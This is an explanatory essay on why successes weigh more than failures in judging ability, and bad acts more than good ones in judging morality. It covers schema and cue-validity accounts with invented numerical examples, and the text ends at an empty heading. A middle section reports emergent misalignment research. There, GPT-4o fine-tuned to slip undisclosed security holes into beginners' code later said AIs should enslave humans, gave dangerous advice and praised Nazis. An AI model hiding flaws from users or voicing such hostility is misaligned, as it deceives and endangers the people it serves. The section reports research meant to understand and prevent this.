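# Why success counts for more than failure in judging ability, and whether fine-tuned AI models follow the same pattern

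## Judging character and judging ability

Impression formation is the part of social psychology that studies how people judge a person from a handful of acts. People seem to follow different rules when they judge character, which includes honesty, fairness and kindness, than when they judge ability, which includes cleverness, skill and competence. Suppose Anna finds a wallet, returns it with the cash still inside, and cheats on an exam the same week. Most people who hear both stories will call her a cheat who once did something decent, rather than a person of average honesty. Now suppose Ben solves a very hard math problem and then fails an easy one. People will tend to think he is smart and made a mistake, and hardly anyone will conclude that his intelligence is average.

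Anna's case illustrates the negativity effect, in which negative information about a person shifts a judgment more than equally extreme positive information does. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, treat it as one instance of a general bias in humans and animals toward giving negative things more weight. The information compared has to be equally extreme, because a murder would outweigh holding a door open even if there were no negativity effect.

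So early experimenters had to match good and bad traits before comparing them. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), a long review of such asymmetries, describes how the psychologist Norman Anderson did this in 1965. He picked favorable and unfavorable trait words that were equally far from the neutral point of a favorability scale, then asked participants to rate imaginary people with those traits. People with only bad traits were rated farther from the middle of the scale than people with only good ones. People with both were rated lower than the average of their traits. This result did not fit Anderson's argument at the time that people simply average what they know.

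The awkwardness goes away if some items count for more than others in the average, and that is the idea behind Fiske's *Attention and weight in person perception* (1980). In its simplest form the weighted model for a person known by two acts is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1,

where R is the overall rating, each s is how good or bad that act looks by itself, and each w is the weight of the act. To take made-up numbers: if one act scores +2 and the other −2, equal weights give a rating of 0. If people instead rate the person at −0.8, the bad act must have a weight of 0.7 and the good act only 0.3. Weight, in other words, is something an experimenter can calculate from ratings without asking anyone what they paid attention to.

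Fiske also measured attention. Across a preliminary scaling study and the main experiment, 126 undergraduates rated how likable they found 16 people shown on slides. Each person appeared in two photographs, one showing behavior related to sociability and the other showing behavior related to civic activism. Fiske had established beforehand how positive or negative each photograph looked. The students changed the slides themselves, so Fiske could measure attention by how long they spent on each one. Negative behaviors and extreme behaviors carried more weight in the ratings, and students also looked at them longer.

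Judging how likable someone is from their sociability or civic activism is different from judging how honest they are from whether they cheat on exams. For moral acts, Baumeister and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Riskey and Birnbaum, subtitled "Two Rights Don't Make Up for a Wrong". Its participants judged people mostly by their worst deed, and adding good deeds to the description improved those judgments only slightly.

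Ben's case is an example of the ability reversal, in which successes shift judgments of ability more than failures do. (Psychologists also call it a positivity effect.) Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions to the rule that bad outweighs good, but this is one they report. In experiments that Skowronski and Carlston published in 1987 and 1992, dishonest acts counted for more than honest ones, while intelligent acts counted for more than stupid ones. The usual explanation is that a brilliant person can do something stupid, but a stupid person can't do something brilliant. A related explanation is that brilliant acts are rare.

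The reversal applies only to how able someone seems, not to how much people like or value that person overall. When Martijn and colleagues (1992) asked for overall impressions of people who were, for example, incorruptible but stupid, or corrupt but clever, the bad trait outweighed the good one whether it concerned morality or ability. Even people who have no doubt that Ben is clever might still like him a little less for failing the easy problem.

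### Weight, revision and expectation

"Counts for more" can mean at least three things, which studies of impression formation often conflate. The first is weight, or how much a single act contributes to a rating when the rater has the whole description to go on, as in Fiske's experiment. The second is revision, or how far a new act changes an impression the rater has already formed. The third is expectation, or what the rater predicts the person will do next in a different situation. These three don't reliably move together.

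Skowronski and Carlston found in 1992 that learning of immoral acts easily overturned a good impression, while learning of moral acts did little to repair a bad one. In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013) reported that immoral acts carried the most weight when people updated their impressions of someone's morality, and high-ability acts carried the most weight when they updated their impressions of someone's ability. This suggests that bad moral impressions may be hard to change.

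Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, found the reverse under different conditions. Their participants watched two strangers (simulated, in fact) repeatedly decide whether to give someone painful electric shocks for money, and tried to predict each choice. The "good" stranger required about £2.40 per shock and the "bad" one about £0.43. Participants easily told the two apart, but they were less certain of their impression of the bad stranger and changed it more readily as new choices came in. When another group predicted the scoring of a strong and a weak basketball player, the researchers found no such difference.

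The results probably clash because the experiments used different material. Older experiments mostly used short descriptions of extreme and rare acts such as theft, and people learn more about a person from a theft than from an ordinary kindness. Siegel and colleagues chose the sequences so that both strangers' choices were equally informative, so an ideal statistical learner would have learned about both at the same rate. A bad act can therefore strongly affect a rating even though a bad impression is easier to change than a good one, and an experiment that measured only the weight of each act would not detect how easily the impressions change.

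The pattern is even less clear when people predict acts from traits. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, argue that such predictions need to be studied separately. When asked about moderate traits and everyday acts, participants thought a fair person was more likely to act unfairly than an unfair person was to act fairly. This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that good people rarely do bad things.

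Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, collected ratings and predictions from the same people. In their first experiment, 72 students learned about eight fictional neighbors, one act at a time, and moved a slider from "very cold" to "very warm" after each act. Over ten acts, ratings rose by about 19 points for the mostly warm neighbors and fell by about 22 for the mostly cold ones, which is not a reliable difference. The students then estimated how likely each neighbor was to do various warm and cold things. They rated warm acts about 35 percentage points more likely than cold ones for warm neighbors, but cold acts only about 10 points more likely than warm ones for cold neighbors. The ratings therefore appeared to show no asymmetry, while the predictions appeared to show one that favored good behavior.

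But that comparison doesn't account for the students' general belief that warm acts are more likely than cold ones, by about 12 points averaged over all the neighbors. Subtracting those 12 points from the warm neighbors' gap and adding them to the cold neighbors' gap makes both gaps almost exactly 23 points. The apparent extra influence of past warmth just reflects that general belief. Testing whether a success "spreads" further than a failure likewise requires knowing what people would have expected with no information.

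This matters especially for the ability reversal because, as Baumeister and colleagues point out, Skowronski and Carlston's 1987 study measured expectations. Participants estimated how likely the person was to act a certain way in future. Strictly speaking, those results support the claim that a good performance leads to stronger predictions about later performances than a bad one does. Whether the predictions extend from Ben's math to his physics, chess or cooking is a separate question.

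### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Language model researchers have encountered a version of that further question, which concerns how a machine actually behaves rather than what a person predicts. A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. Developers then train it to answer questions as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually requests paired with replies. Each round of training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make replies like those in the examples more probable.

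Fine-tuning a model only on examples of Python programming can unexpectedly change how it behaves on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model then began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code.

Evans, a co-author, explains the design in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*. In each example, a user who seems to be a novice asks for some simple Python, and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version published in Nature that January, there were 6,000 such tasks, and the fine-tuned model went on to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to do. But when the researchers asked for its thoughts on humans and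 AIs, it sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans. In response to other questions, it gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazis. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to people, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

This is called emergent misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behavior across many subjects after fine-tuning on bad behavior in one narrow subject. The rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a longer list of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts it at around 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

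The control datasets make the experiment relevant to judging character and ability. Evans reports that the misalignment did not appear when the researchers replaced the insecure code with secure code. There was also basically none when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it and give a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The insecure-code model also behaved quite differently from a "jailbroken" model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It still refused most of those requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

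So the same flawed code seems to have very different effects depending on whether it deceives someone, though this contrast may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. After training, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time with the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% with the educational version, which if anything reverses the contrast. At the first step of training, the insecure version did push the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers, so perhaps the difference exists in small models but is too weak to show up in their answers.

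The leading explanation for why training on code changes a model's answers to questions about humanity involves personas. A persona is a character that a model has learned to simulate and that shapes its answers on many subjects. The text a model learns from contains villains, trolls and con artists as well as patient teachers, and the helpful assistant is one character among many. According to Evans, a well-meaning assistant would hardly ever slip a security hole into a beginner's program, but a malicious one might well do so. Training on thousands of such replies therefore makes the assistant a bit more malicious at each step. In principle it could become malicious only when writing code, but the examples don't reward good behavior elsewhere, so nothing confines the change to code.

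Researchers have found direct evidence of something like this inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke GPT-4o's internal activity into components and found one, which they called the "toxic persona", that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Adding more of it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced and suppressed misalignment in the same way in open models, with misalignment rates of up to 62%.

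None of this settles whether bad work reflects on character or ability. Insecure code is bad conduct when a programmer hides the flaw from a beginner, but it's also bad programming. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the persona account as a shift away from a "competent assistant" and toward malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters, which doesn't separate ability from character. A programmer who leaves holes in code through ignorance is neither a competent assistant nor a malicious character. The educational examples don't show such a programmer either, because in them the user asked for the flaw.

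The effect of training on good examples is even less clear. Secure code produced no misalignment, but GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers on those questions was already 0%, so it could not improve. A score for harmful answers also wouldn't measure whether practice at careful programming had made the model more careful at, say, arithmetic or legal drafting. That would require a test of breadth, which is how far a trained behavior appears in subjects absent from the training examples, and the test would have to cover quality of work as well as conduct.

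No published experiment appears to have compared moral, immoral, competent and incompetent training data in this way. If fine-tuned models generalize the way people judge, training on immoral examples might affect a model's behavior more broadly than training on moral ones, just as Anna's cheating outweighs the wallet. For ability, the pattern might reverse, with narrow competent training having broader effects than narrow incompetent training.

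## Why a success can prove ability when a failure cannot disprove it

The usual explanation of the ability reversal is that only brilliant people can do brilliant things. The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer gave this explanation its standard form in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979), which proposed that people interpret an act using beliefs, called schemata, about who could or would do it. Suppose Carla swims across a wide lake. People who believe that only strong swimmers can get across will conclude that she is a strong swimmer. If Dan turns back halfway, people will conclude very little about him as long as they believe that strong swimmers sometimes turn back too, because of cramp, cold water or boredom.

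The theory therefore uses people's expectations about behavior to explain how they judge others. Researchers can test it by describing an act and asking participants what the person who did it is like, or by describing a person and asking what acts to expect.

### Three schemata

Reeder and Brewer's schemata differ in how much they assume a trait limits a person's behavior. A fully restrictive schema ties each version of a trait to only one kind of behavior. Handedness comes close to this. People expect right-handers to write with the right hand and left-handers with the left, so seeing someone sign a form once is enough to tell which they are. Few traits of character or ability limit behavior this strictly.

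Under a partially restrictive schema, a trait makes some behavior more usual, but people high or low in the trait can still act out of character. Brown and Trafimow (2017), in *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect*, use kindness as an example. An observer who sees one unkind act can't be sure the person is unkind, because that person may have been in a bad mood or the other person may have been unkind first. A single kind act is no more conclusive. In either case, the observer will want to know the circumstances and perhaps see several more acts before deciding.

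The ability reversal depends on a hierarchically restrictive schema, which is the belief that being at one end of a trait limits what a person can or will do, while being at the other end leaves the full range open. According to *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), people believe that a highly competent person can perform at many levels, depending on motivation and the demands of the task, but that an incompetent person can perform only at a low level.

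A little notation helps here, though it isn't Reeder and Brewer's. Let A be the best that a person can do and P the level of one performance. Then

P ≤ A.

Suppose Ben solves a problem of difficulty 9 on a ten-point scale. His ability must be at least 9. If he then fails a problem of difficulty 3, his performance on that problem was below 3, but A can still be 9. He might have been tired, misread the question, run out of time or not cared. He might even have failed on purpose, as adults do when they let a child win at chess. After several performances, all the observer knows is that

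A ≥ max(P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ),

so the best performance counts and the others drop out. In Kim and colleagues' example, one home run makes someone a home run hitter in other people's eyes, even if strikeouts follow.

The same reasoning applies in the middle of the scale. As Rusconi and colleagues describe the schema, moderately intelligent and moderately unintelligent people can both behave very unintelligently, but neither is likely to do anything extremely intelligent.

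### Why morality runs the other way

For honesty, people expect the good end of the trait to restrict behavior. According to Kim and colleagues, they believe that people with high integrity refrain from dishonesty in any situation, while people with low integrity are honest or dishonest depending on their incentives and opportunities. An honest act is therefore weak evidence, because a dishonest person would also behave honestly if it benefited them or if someone was watching. Anna may have returned the wallet because she hoped for a reward. But people who believe that honest students never cheat can explain her cheating only by concluding that she is dishonest.

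In the notation above, honesty sets a floor rather than a ceiling, so only the worst act counts. That fits Riskey and Birnbaum's finding that people judged others mostly by their worst deed. It also fits Kim and colleagues' other example, in which someone who embezzles once remains an embezzler, even after years without another theft.

However, the limit on ability has a different basis from the limit on honesty. A weak swimmer can't cross the lake no matter how much she wants to, so the upper limit on ability is close to a fact about the world. An honest person is able to lie, so the lower limit on honesty is only a belief about what honest people will do. Reeder and Brewer showed that people treat some traits this way but did not explain why, as Brown and Trafimow acknowledge. That missing explanation matters more for morality, where nothing physical enforces the limit.

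Brown and Trafimow class the moral traits of honesty and loyalty as hierarchically restrictive, but friendliness and charity as only partially restrictive. They connect this division to Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect duties, such as not lying, which allow no exceptions, and imperfect duties, such as giving to charity, which a decent person may sometimes skip. In earlier experiments by Trafimow and Trafimow, participants gave up a good opinion of someone faster when the person violated a perfect duty than an imperfect one, and they made allowances for circumstances only when the duty was imperfect. An experimenter who uses stingy acts rather than dishonest ones to represent immorality might therefore find no negativity effect.

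The schema also predicts that observers will look for excuses after a failure, by asking how hard the task was, whether the person was trying and how often this happens. Those questions should hardly matter after an impressive success. Brown and Trafimow give this prediction in a table, but two consecutive sentences in their text reverse it for ability.

### What people try to do, can do and usually do

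Reeder, Messick and van Avermaet's *Dimensional Asymmetry in Attributional Inference* (1977) is the earliest of ten studies that Brown and Trafimow cite in support of the theory. Reeder or Trafimow is an author of each one. This isn't a flaw in any single study, but it makes Skowronski and Carlston's experiments more valuable, because those two researchers found the same opposite patterns for honesty and intelligence while favoring a different explanation, based on how informative each act is.

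In 1982 Reeder and colleagues tested the expectations directly by naming a trait and asking what behavior would follow. According to Rusconi and colleagues, the method drew on the psychologist Fritz Heider's analysis of action and distinguished what a person would try to do, could do and generally does. The traits concerned morality, ability or preference.

When asked what people could do, participants thought a very unintelligent person was unlikely to be able to play a highly intelligent one convincingly, and that a very intelligent person was more capable of playing an unintelligent one. When asked what people would try to do for a reward, they thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. The schema predicts these opposite patterns for intelligence and honesty.

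Answers to the question about what people generally do showed no such clear split between morality and ability, at least where the trait or behavior was moderate. But in later studies, Skowronski and Carlston asked a similar question about likely behavior and did find the split, as did Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone.

The choice of question matters because each clear result came from the question best suited to its trait. Asking whether an honest person *can* lie would presumably have removed the lower limit on how she is expected to behave, since honest people are able to lie. Asking what a clever person *usually* does would make a stupid act surprising, since clever people usually do clever things. The schema leads to the ability reversal only if we assume that observers judge ability by what a person could do and honesty by what a person would do.

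That assumption is reasonable for a single feat, but less so for a long record. Suppose a surgeon once completed the hardest operation in her field and has since botched four routine ones. If only her best performance counts, she may be the most able surgeon in the hospital, yet no sensible patient would choose her. "Ability" can mean the best someone can do or how well they reliably perform, and the ceiling argument concerns only the first.

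### A single experiment on both domains

Brown and Trafimow tested morality and ability, good and bad acts, and hierarchically and partially restrictive traits in one experiment. Their 125 students read 32 short scenarios. In one, James voiced his opinion and backed it with evidence. The hierarchically restrictive ability traits were intelligence and creativity, and the partially restrictive ones were sociability and studiousness. The students rated each person on the relevant trait on a seven-point scale, and separately rated how pleasant or unpleasant the act made them feel. The researchers had chosen acts that were about equally strong examples of their traits.

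If intelligent and dishonest acts are diagnostic, meaning that they separate people who have a trait from people who have the opposite trait, students should judge them faster. Students took about 2.9 seconds to judge the intelligent, creative, dishonest and disloyal acts, and 3.3 seconds to judge all the others. This result fits the schema best. But the comparison pools ability with morality, so the dishonest and disloyal acts could account for most of the difference. The reported statistics are also inconsistent, because a t value of −1.99 in a sample this size corresponds to a significance level of about 0.05, not the reported level of below 0.001.

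Trait ratings were more extreme for moral acts than for ability acts, averaging 2.14 points from the average rating compared with 1.74. The schema does not predict which would be more extreme. Under the schema, a dishonest or disloyal act should be conclusive whoever commits it, but students judged women more harshly than men for such acts (2.65 points compared with 2.29). The men and women in the scenarios did different things, though, so some of this gap may come from the acts themselves.

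Brown and Trafimow don't report whether intelligent acts moved ratings further than unintelligent ones, which is the crucial comparison for the ability reversal. Their scoring method would also have distorted this comparison. They measured each rating from the overall average, which was a third of a point from the neutral middle of the scale, so good and bad acts that moved ratings equally far from neutral would have received different scores.

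The scenarios were a weak test of the ceiling anyway. The intelligent acts were backing up an opinion with evidence and being goal-oriented in one's career, and many people of modest intelligence do both. One of the unintelligent acts was not trying to learn anything new, which is a lack of effort rather than a failed attempt. None of the acts was comparable to solving a problem that most people could not solve.

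### Admitting to a failure

Kim and colleagues used the schema to predict how people should respond to an accusation. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether an apology or a denial does more to restore trust. In one study, viewers of a staged political debate gave more votes to a candidate who denied sexual or financial misconduct than to one who apologized. In another, people thought less badly of a fictitious senator who denied taking a bribe than of one who admitted it. But an apology restored cooperation better than a denial did after one party had taken advantage of another.

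If a failure is poor evidence of incompetence, admitting to it should damage trust only a little, and the apology can help by signaling that it won't happen again. Admitting to dishonesty should damage trust a lot. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in two studies, where apologies repaired trust better than denials after accusations of incompetence, but denials worked better after accusations of dishonesty.

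This supports the schema's account of failure, but the result may have another explanation. People may think that skills are easier to improve than character, which would make an apology for incompetence a more believable promise to do better. The older finding about cooperation is also hard to reconcile with this result, since taking advantage of someone looks more like a lapse of integrity than of competence. The comparison covered only accusations, so it could not show whether a success counts for more than a failure.

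### When success doesn't require ability

The ceiling argument applies only to tasks that a person without the ability can't pass. Brown and Trafimow illustrate this with basketball. Someone who can't slam-dunk has almost no chance of doing it by accident, so a single dunk is convincing evidence of ability. A single free throw isn't convincing, because mediocre players make them fairly often. Since both are basketball skills, the schema seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the trait.

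Luck and help can be added to the notation:

P = A − S + L,

where S is the shortfall from tiredness, lack of effort and the like, and L is the boost from luck, guessing or help. Neither can be negative. If L is always zero, P can never exceed A, and a success proves ability. Once L can be large, a good performance no longer sets a firm lower limit on ability. A student who answers one four-option question correctly had a one-in-four chance of doing so by guessing. Ten correct answers in a row would happen by guessing less than once in a million attempts, so repetition can restore what a single success has lost. It can't do so if the student copied all ten from a neighbor.

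Ordinary clever acts are also weak evidence of intelligence, because almost anyone might manage them. Rusconi and colleagues cite work by Rothbart and Park in which people thought that "intelligent", like "honest", takes many instances to confirm and few to disconfirm. That contradicts the idea that one success is enough, unless people were thinking of such ordinary acts.

Observers may not notice when luck or help is involved. *Correspondence Bias* reports that people infer stable characteristics, including ability, even from behavior that the situation caused. They might therefore credit the student who copied with real knowledge. But the same bias would also lead them to blame low ability for failure at an unfair task, so it can't by itself explain why successes should count for more.

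### When failure has no excuse

The argument also depends on S being uncertain, because a failure leaves ability in doubt only when something else could explain it. If an observer knows that Ben was rested, had plenty of time and badly wanted to solve the easy problem, S is close to zero. Without luck, P then equals A, and the failure shows that his ability is below 3 just as firmly as a success would show that it was at least 3. The observer would then have to explain how Ben solved the hard problem earlier.

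Other people's reactions can suggest or rule out an excuse for a failure. Kaspar and Stelz, in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, describe how blame after a failure sometimes makes a person seem more able, while praise after a success can make them seem less able. A teacher who scolds a pupil for failing presumably thinks the pupil could have passed, and one who heavily praises an easy success may have expected less.

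Teachers don't always reason about effort as the argument assumes. *Attributions of ability and motivation in a natural setting* (1980) examined how 17 teachers judged 415 pupils in grades six to eight. The teachers were more confident in their judgments when a pupil's performance was extreme, especially when it was extremely good, as the schema would lead us to expect. But if low effort excuses a poor result, then of two pupils with the same results, the one who tried less should seem more able, a trade-off Heider had proposed. Instead, among pupils with equal performance, the teachers saw those they considered more motivated as more able. Perhaps they thought well of some pupils in every respect. Even so, a teacher who judges this way is not using low effort to explain away a pupil's poor results.

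The difficulty of the task matters for similar reasons. Crossing the lake is good evidence that Carla can swim well, but turning back is poor evidence that Dan can't. Failure is the stronger evidence when the task is easy, such as swimming one width of a pool's shallow end. Almost everyone who has learned to swim can do that, so success doesn't show unusual ability, but a healthy adult who tries hard and fails very probably can't swim.

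## How rarity makes an act informative

The ceiling argument treats an act as either possible or impossible for someone without the ability. Most of the acts people judge each other by are less clear-cut, since mediocre players sink free throws and honest students occasionally cheat. Skowronski and Carlston proposed an account in which acts can be more or less informative. In their view, an observer with mixed evidence about Anna is deciding whether she is an honest or a dishonest person, and each act counts for more the more exclusive it is to one of those categories. Her cheating counts for more than her returning a wallet, because honest and dishonest people both return wallets but the people who cheat are mostly dishonest.

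Older explanations covered only half of the pattern. Fiske suggested that negative acts carry more weight because they are rarer and so get more attention. Michael Birnbaum and Robert Wyer suggested that negative traits are clearer evidence because they have a narrower range of meaning than positive ones. Either idea could explain why Anna's cheating outweighs the wallet. But if bad acts are generally rarer or clearer, Ben's failure on the easy problem should outweigh his success on the hard one, and it doesn't. Skowronski and Carlston, who reviewed the competing explanations in 1989, avoid this difficulty because in their account both good and bad acts can belong exclusively to a category.

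### Cue validity

The measure they used is cue validity, which comes from research on how people sort things into categories. Feathers have high cue validity for birds because hardly anything else has them, while eyes have low cue validity because most animals have them. For a person's act and a pair of opposite traits, the formula is

V = p(act | trait) / [p(act | trait) + p(act | opposite trait)],

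where p(act | trait) is the probability that someone with the trait would do this. V is 0.5 if both kinds of people are equally likely to do it, and 1 if only people with the trait ever would.

The likelihood ratio, L, expresses the same information as the first probability divided by the second. An act that is eight times as likely from a dishonest person as from an honest one has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a cue validity of 8/9, or about 0.89. Likelihood ratios are easier to use when there are several acts, because an observer can multiply the ratios if the acts are independent.

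In either version, only the ratio between the two groups' rates matters. If 40% of dishonest people and 5% of honest people would do something, L is 8. If 0.4% and 0.05% would do it, the act is a hundred times rarer, but L is still 8.

Skowronski and Carlston's 1987 study collected the expectations needed for such a calculation by asking participants how likely honest, dishonest, intelligent and stupid people were to do various moderate and extreme things. Participants expected honest people to act dishonestly less often than dishonest people act honestly, and stupid people to act intelligently less often than intelligent people act stupidly. A dishonest act therefore points fairly exclusively to a dishonest person, and an intelligent act to an intelligent person, while an honest or stupid act could come from almost anybody.

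Rusconi and colleagues point out that the 1987 results for acts that went against a person's trait combined moderate and extreme acts. The only comparison between the two found, unsurprisingly, that participants thought people were more likely to act moderately out of character than extremely so. The study therefore establishes the two opposite patterns for the mixture of acts it used, but not for everyday acts alone.

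### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40% of dishonest students and 5% of honest ones would cheat in a given exam, and that 50% of able students and 3% of the others could solve a certain hard problem. The last two rows of the table add an easy problem, which 99% of able students and 70% of the others would get right. The observer starts out thinking that a student is as likely to be honest as dishonest, and as likely to be able as not.

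| What the student does | Probability in the category it favors | Probability in the other category | Likelihood ratio | Observer's belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 0.40 (dishonest) | 0.05 (honest) | 8 | 89% dishonest |
| Doesn't cheat | 0.95 (honest) | 0.60 (dishonest) | 1.6 | 61% honest |
| Solves the hard problem | 0.50 (able) | 0.03 (unable) | 17 | 94% able |
| Fails the hard problem | 0.97 (unable) | 0.50 (able) | 1.9 | 66% unable |
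| Solves the easy problem | 0.99 (able) | 0.70 (unable) | 1.4 | 59% able |
| Fails the easy problem | 0.30 (unable) | 0.01 (able) | 30 | 97% unable |

The first four rows reproduce the standard pattern. Cheating is much stronger evidence than not cheating, and solving the hard problem is much stronger evidence than failing it. (Because the observer starts from even odds, the belief in the last column equals the cue validity of the act.)

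The example also shows why some impressions are hard to undo. After seeing a student cheat once, the observer would have to see the same student take five exams honestly before honesty became the more likely explanation again, since 1.6 to the fourth power is still less than 8. This fits Skowronski and Carlston's 1992 finding that moral acts did little to repair a bad impression. Similarly, it takes five failures on the hard problem to cancel one success.

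But five failures do cancel the success, whereas under the ceiling argument no number of failures could. In the category account, each failure is weak evidence and the evidence adds up, so the account can handle the case of the surgeon who botched four routine operations after one very hard one. The ceiling argument is the special case in which an unable person has exactly zero probability of succeeding, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. If that probability is even 3%, to allow for guessing and luck, a long enough run of failures will outweigh any success.

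### Task difficulty

In the last two rows of the table, the ability reversal disappears. As with swimming one width of a pool's shallow end, failing the easy problem is far more informative than solving it, with likelihood ratios of 30 and 1.4 respectively. The category account therefore implies that successes count for more than failures only on hard tasks, and that failures count for more on easy ones. The two count equally when about half of a mixed group would pass, assuming the group has equal numbers of able and unable people.

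Whether success or failure counts for more therefore depends on the examples an experimenter chooses. An experimenter who illustrates intelligence with a brilliant feat and stupidity with a slip that anyone might make will find that success counts for more. One who pairs a routine success with a failure at something nearly everybody can do should find the opposite, even with the same participants and the same trait. Baumeister and colleagues call the exceptions to the general negativity effect "carefully crafted". They may have meant that exceptions are few, but the phrase also fairly describes how the examples must be chosen to produce the reversal.

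Ben's story is a difficult case because both of his results are informative and they point in opposite directions. With the numbers in the table, his success favors ability by 17 to 1 and his failure counts against it by 30 to 1, so an observer would conclude that Ben is probably not able. People who still think he is clever are probably assuming that clever people fail easy problems more than 1% of the time. If the figure is 5%, failing the easy problem has a likelihood ratio of only 6, and the success clearly outweighs it. So even the textbook case of the reversal depends on how often the observer thinks able people are careless.

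Temptation plays a role in moral acts like that of difficulty in problems. Suppose a finder could keep a bag of untraceable cash with no risk, and that 97% of dishonest people and half of honest people would keep it, the same percentages as in the hard-problem example. Returning the cash then has a likelihood ratio of 17 in favor of honesty, while keeping it has a ratio of only 1.9 in favor of dishonesty, so the negativity effect should reverse. If the category account is right, neither effect is inherent to its domain. The two domains may differ mainly because people associate morality with rules that nearly everyone is supposed to follow, and ability with things that only a few can do.

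People appear to use task difficulty and past accuracy in roughly this way when they judge someone else's competence. An experiment that uses only impressive successes and ordinary failures can't show whether they do so precisely enough to produce the crossover.

### Is it enough for an act to be rare?

Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues argued for a simpler explanation than cue validity, in which the perceived frequency of an act explains both the negativity effect for morality and its reversal for ability. People think that very immoral acts and very able performances are both uncommon, and they give uncommon acts more weight. On this account, observers don't need beliefs about what honest or dishonest people in particular would do.

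This is attractive as psychology because it is much easier to learn how often people do something overall. Anyone can notice how often people cheat. To find out how often *dishonest* people cheat, an observer would first have to know who is dishonest, which is what they are trying to work out.

There is also a mathematical reason why the simpler rule works so well. Imagine an observer who is about to see whether a student solves a problem. Averaged over both possible results, the observer's belief that the student is able can't be expected to go up or down, because someone who expected to become more confident should be more confident already. It follows that

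p(success) × (rise in belief after success) = p(failure) × (fall in belief after failure).

In the example, 26.5% of a mixed group would solve the hard problem and 73.5% would fail. Success raises the observer's belief that the student is able by 44 percentage points, from 50% to 94%, and failure lowers it by 16 points. Multiplying each change by the probability of its outcome gives about 12 points in both cases. For a consistent observer, these products are always equal, whatever share of students are able, so the rarer of a test's two outcomes must move the belief further.

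Impression-formation experiments usually compare different acts, such as returning a wallet and cheating on an exam, rather than two outcomes of the same test. For different acts, the rarer one isn't guaranteed to be more informative. Winning a raffle is rare, but clever people and stupid people are equally likely to win one, so its cue validity for intelligence is 0.5 and it isn't evidence of it either way. Solving an olympiad math problem may be just as rare and tell us a great deal about intelligence. Some acts are also rare only because the opportunity is rare. Few people have pulled someone from a burning car, mainly because few people have come across one.

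So frequency can't fully explain what makes an act informative, although people could still use it as a shortcut. To test whether people rely on an act's rarity or on how exclusively one kind of person does it, an experiment would need acts that are equally rare overall but differ in exclusivity. Very immoral acts and very able performances don't meet this condition, since people think of them as both uncommon and typical of one kind of person. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues found that less frequent acts weighed more heavily in people's judgments, which either explanation predicts.

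### Brain activity

Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues also used brain imaging to look for a common process. As participants updated their impressions of people, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower side of the front of the brain, increased more for immoral acts and acts that showed high ability. Activity there also varied with how common participants thought the acts were.

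Three regions on the left side of the brain, including the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, at first looked similar, but further analysis found that they responded mainly to immoral acts. This fits poorly with the idea of a single principle. If rarity were all that mattered, a rare feat of ability should engage the same regions as a rare immoral act, but only the region on the right clearly responded to both.

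A follow-up study, *Neural dissociations between meaningful and mere inconsistency in impression updating* (Mende-Siedlecki and Todorov, 2016), tested whether these regions might respond to any surprise rather than to a real change of opinion about someone. Participants saw some people whose behavior changed in a way that revealed something about them, and others whose behavior merely differed from what they had just done. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the neighboring inferior frontal gyrus, both on the left side, responded most to unexpected immoral acts. Other regions, including parts of the cingulate cortex deep in the middle of the brain, responded more to mundane inconsistencies. Surprise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the activity in the two left-side regions.

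The imaging is less useful for choosing between frequency and cue validity. Brain activity that tracks how rare an act is will also track how exclusively it belongs to one category, as long as the two are correlated in the acts that participants read. The scans also suggest that immoral acts get some processing of their own, beyond whatever they share with other rare acts.

### Frequency among people with each trait

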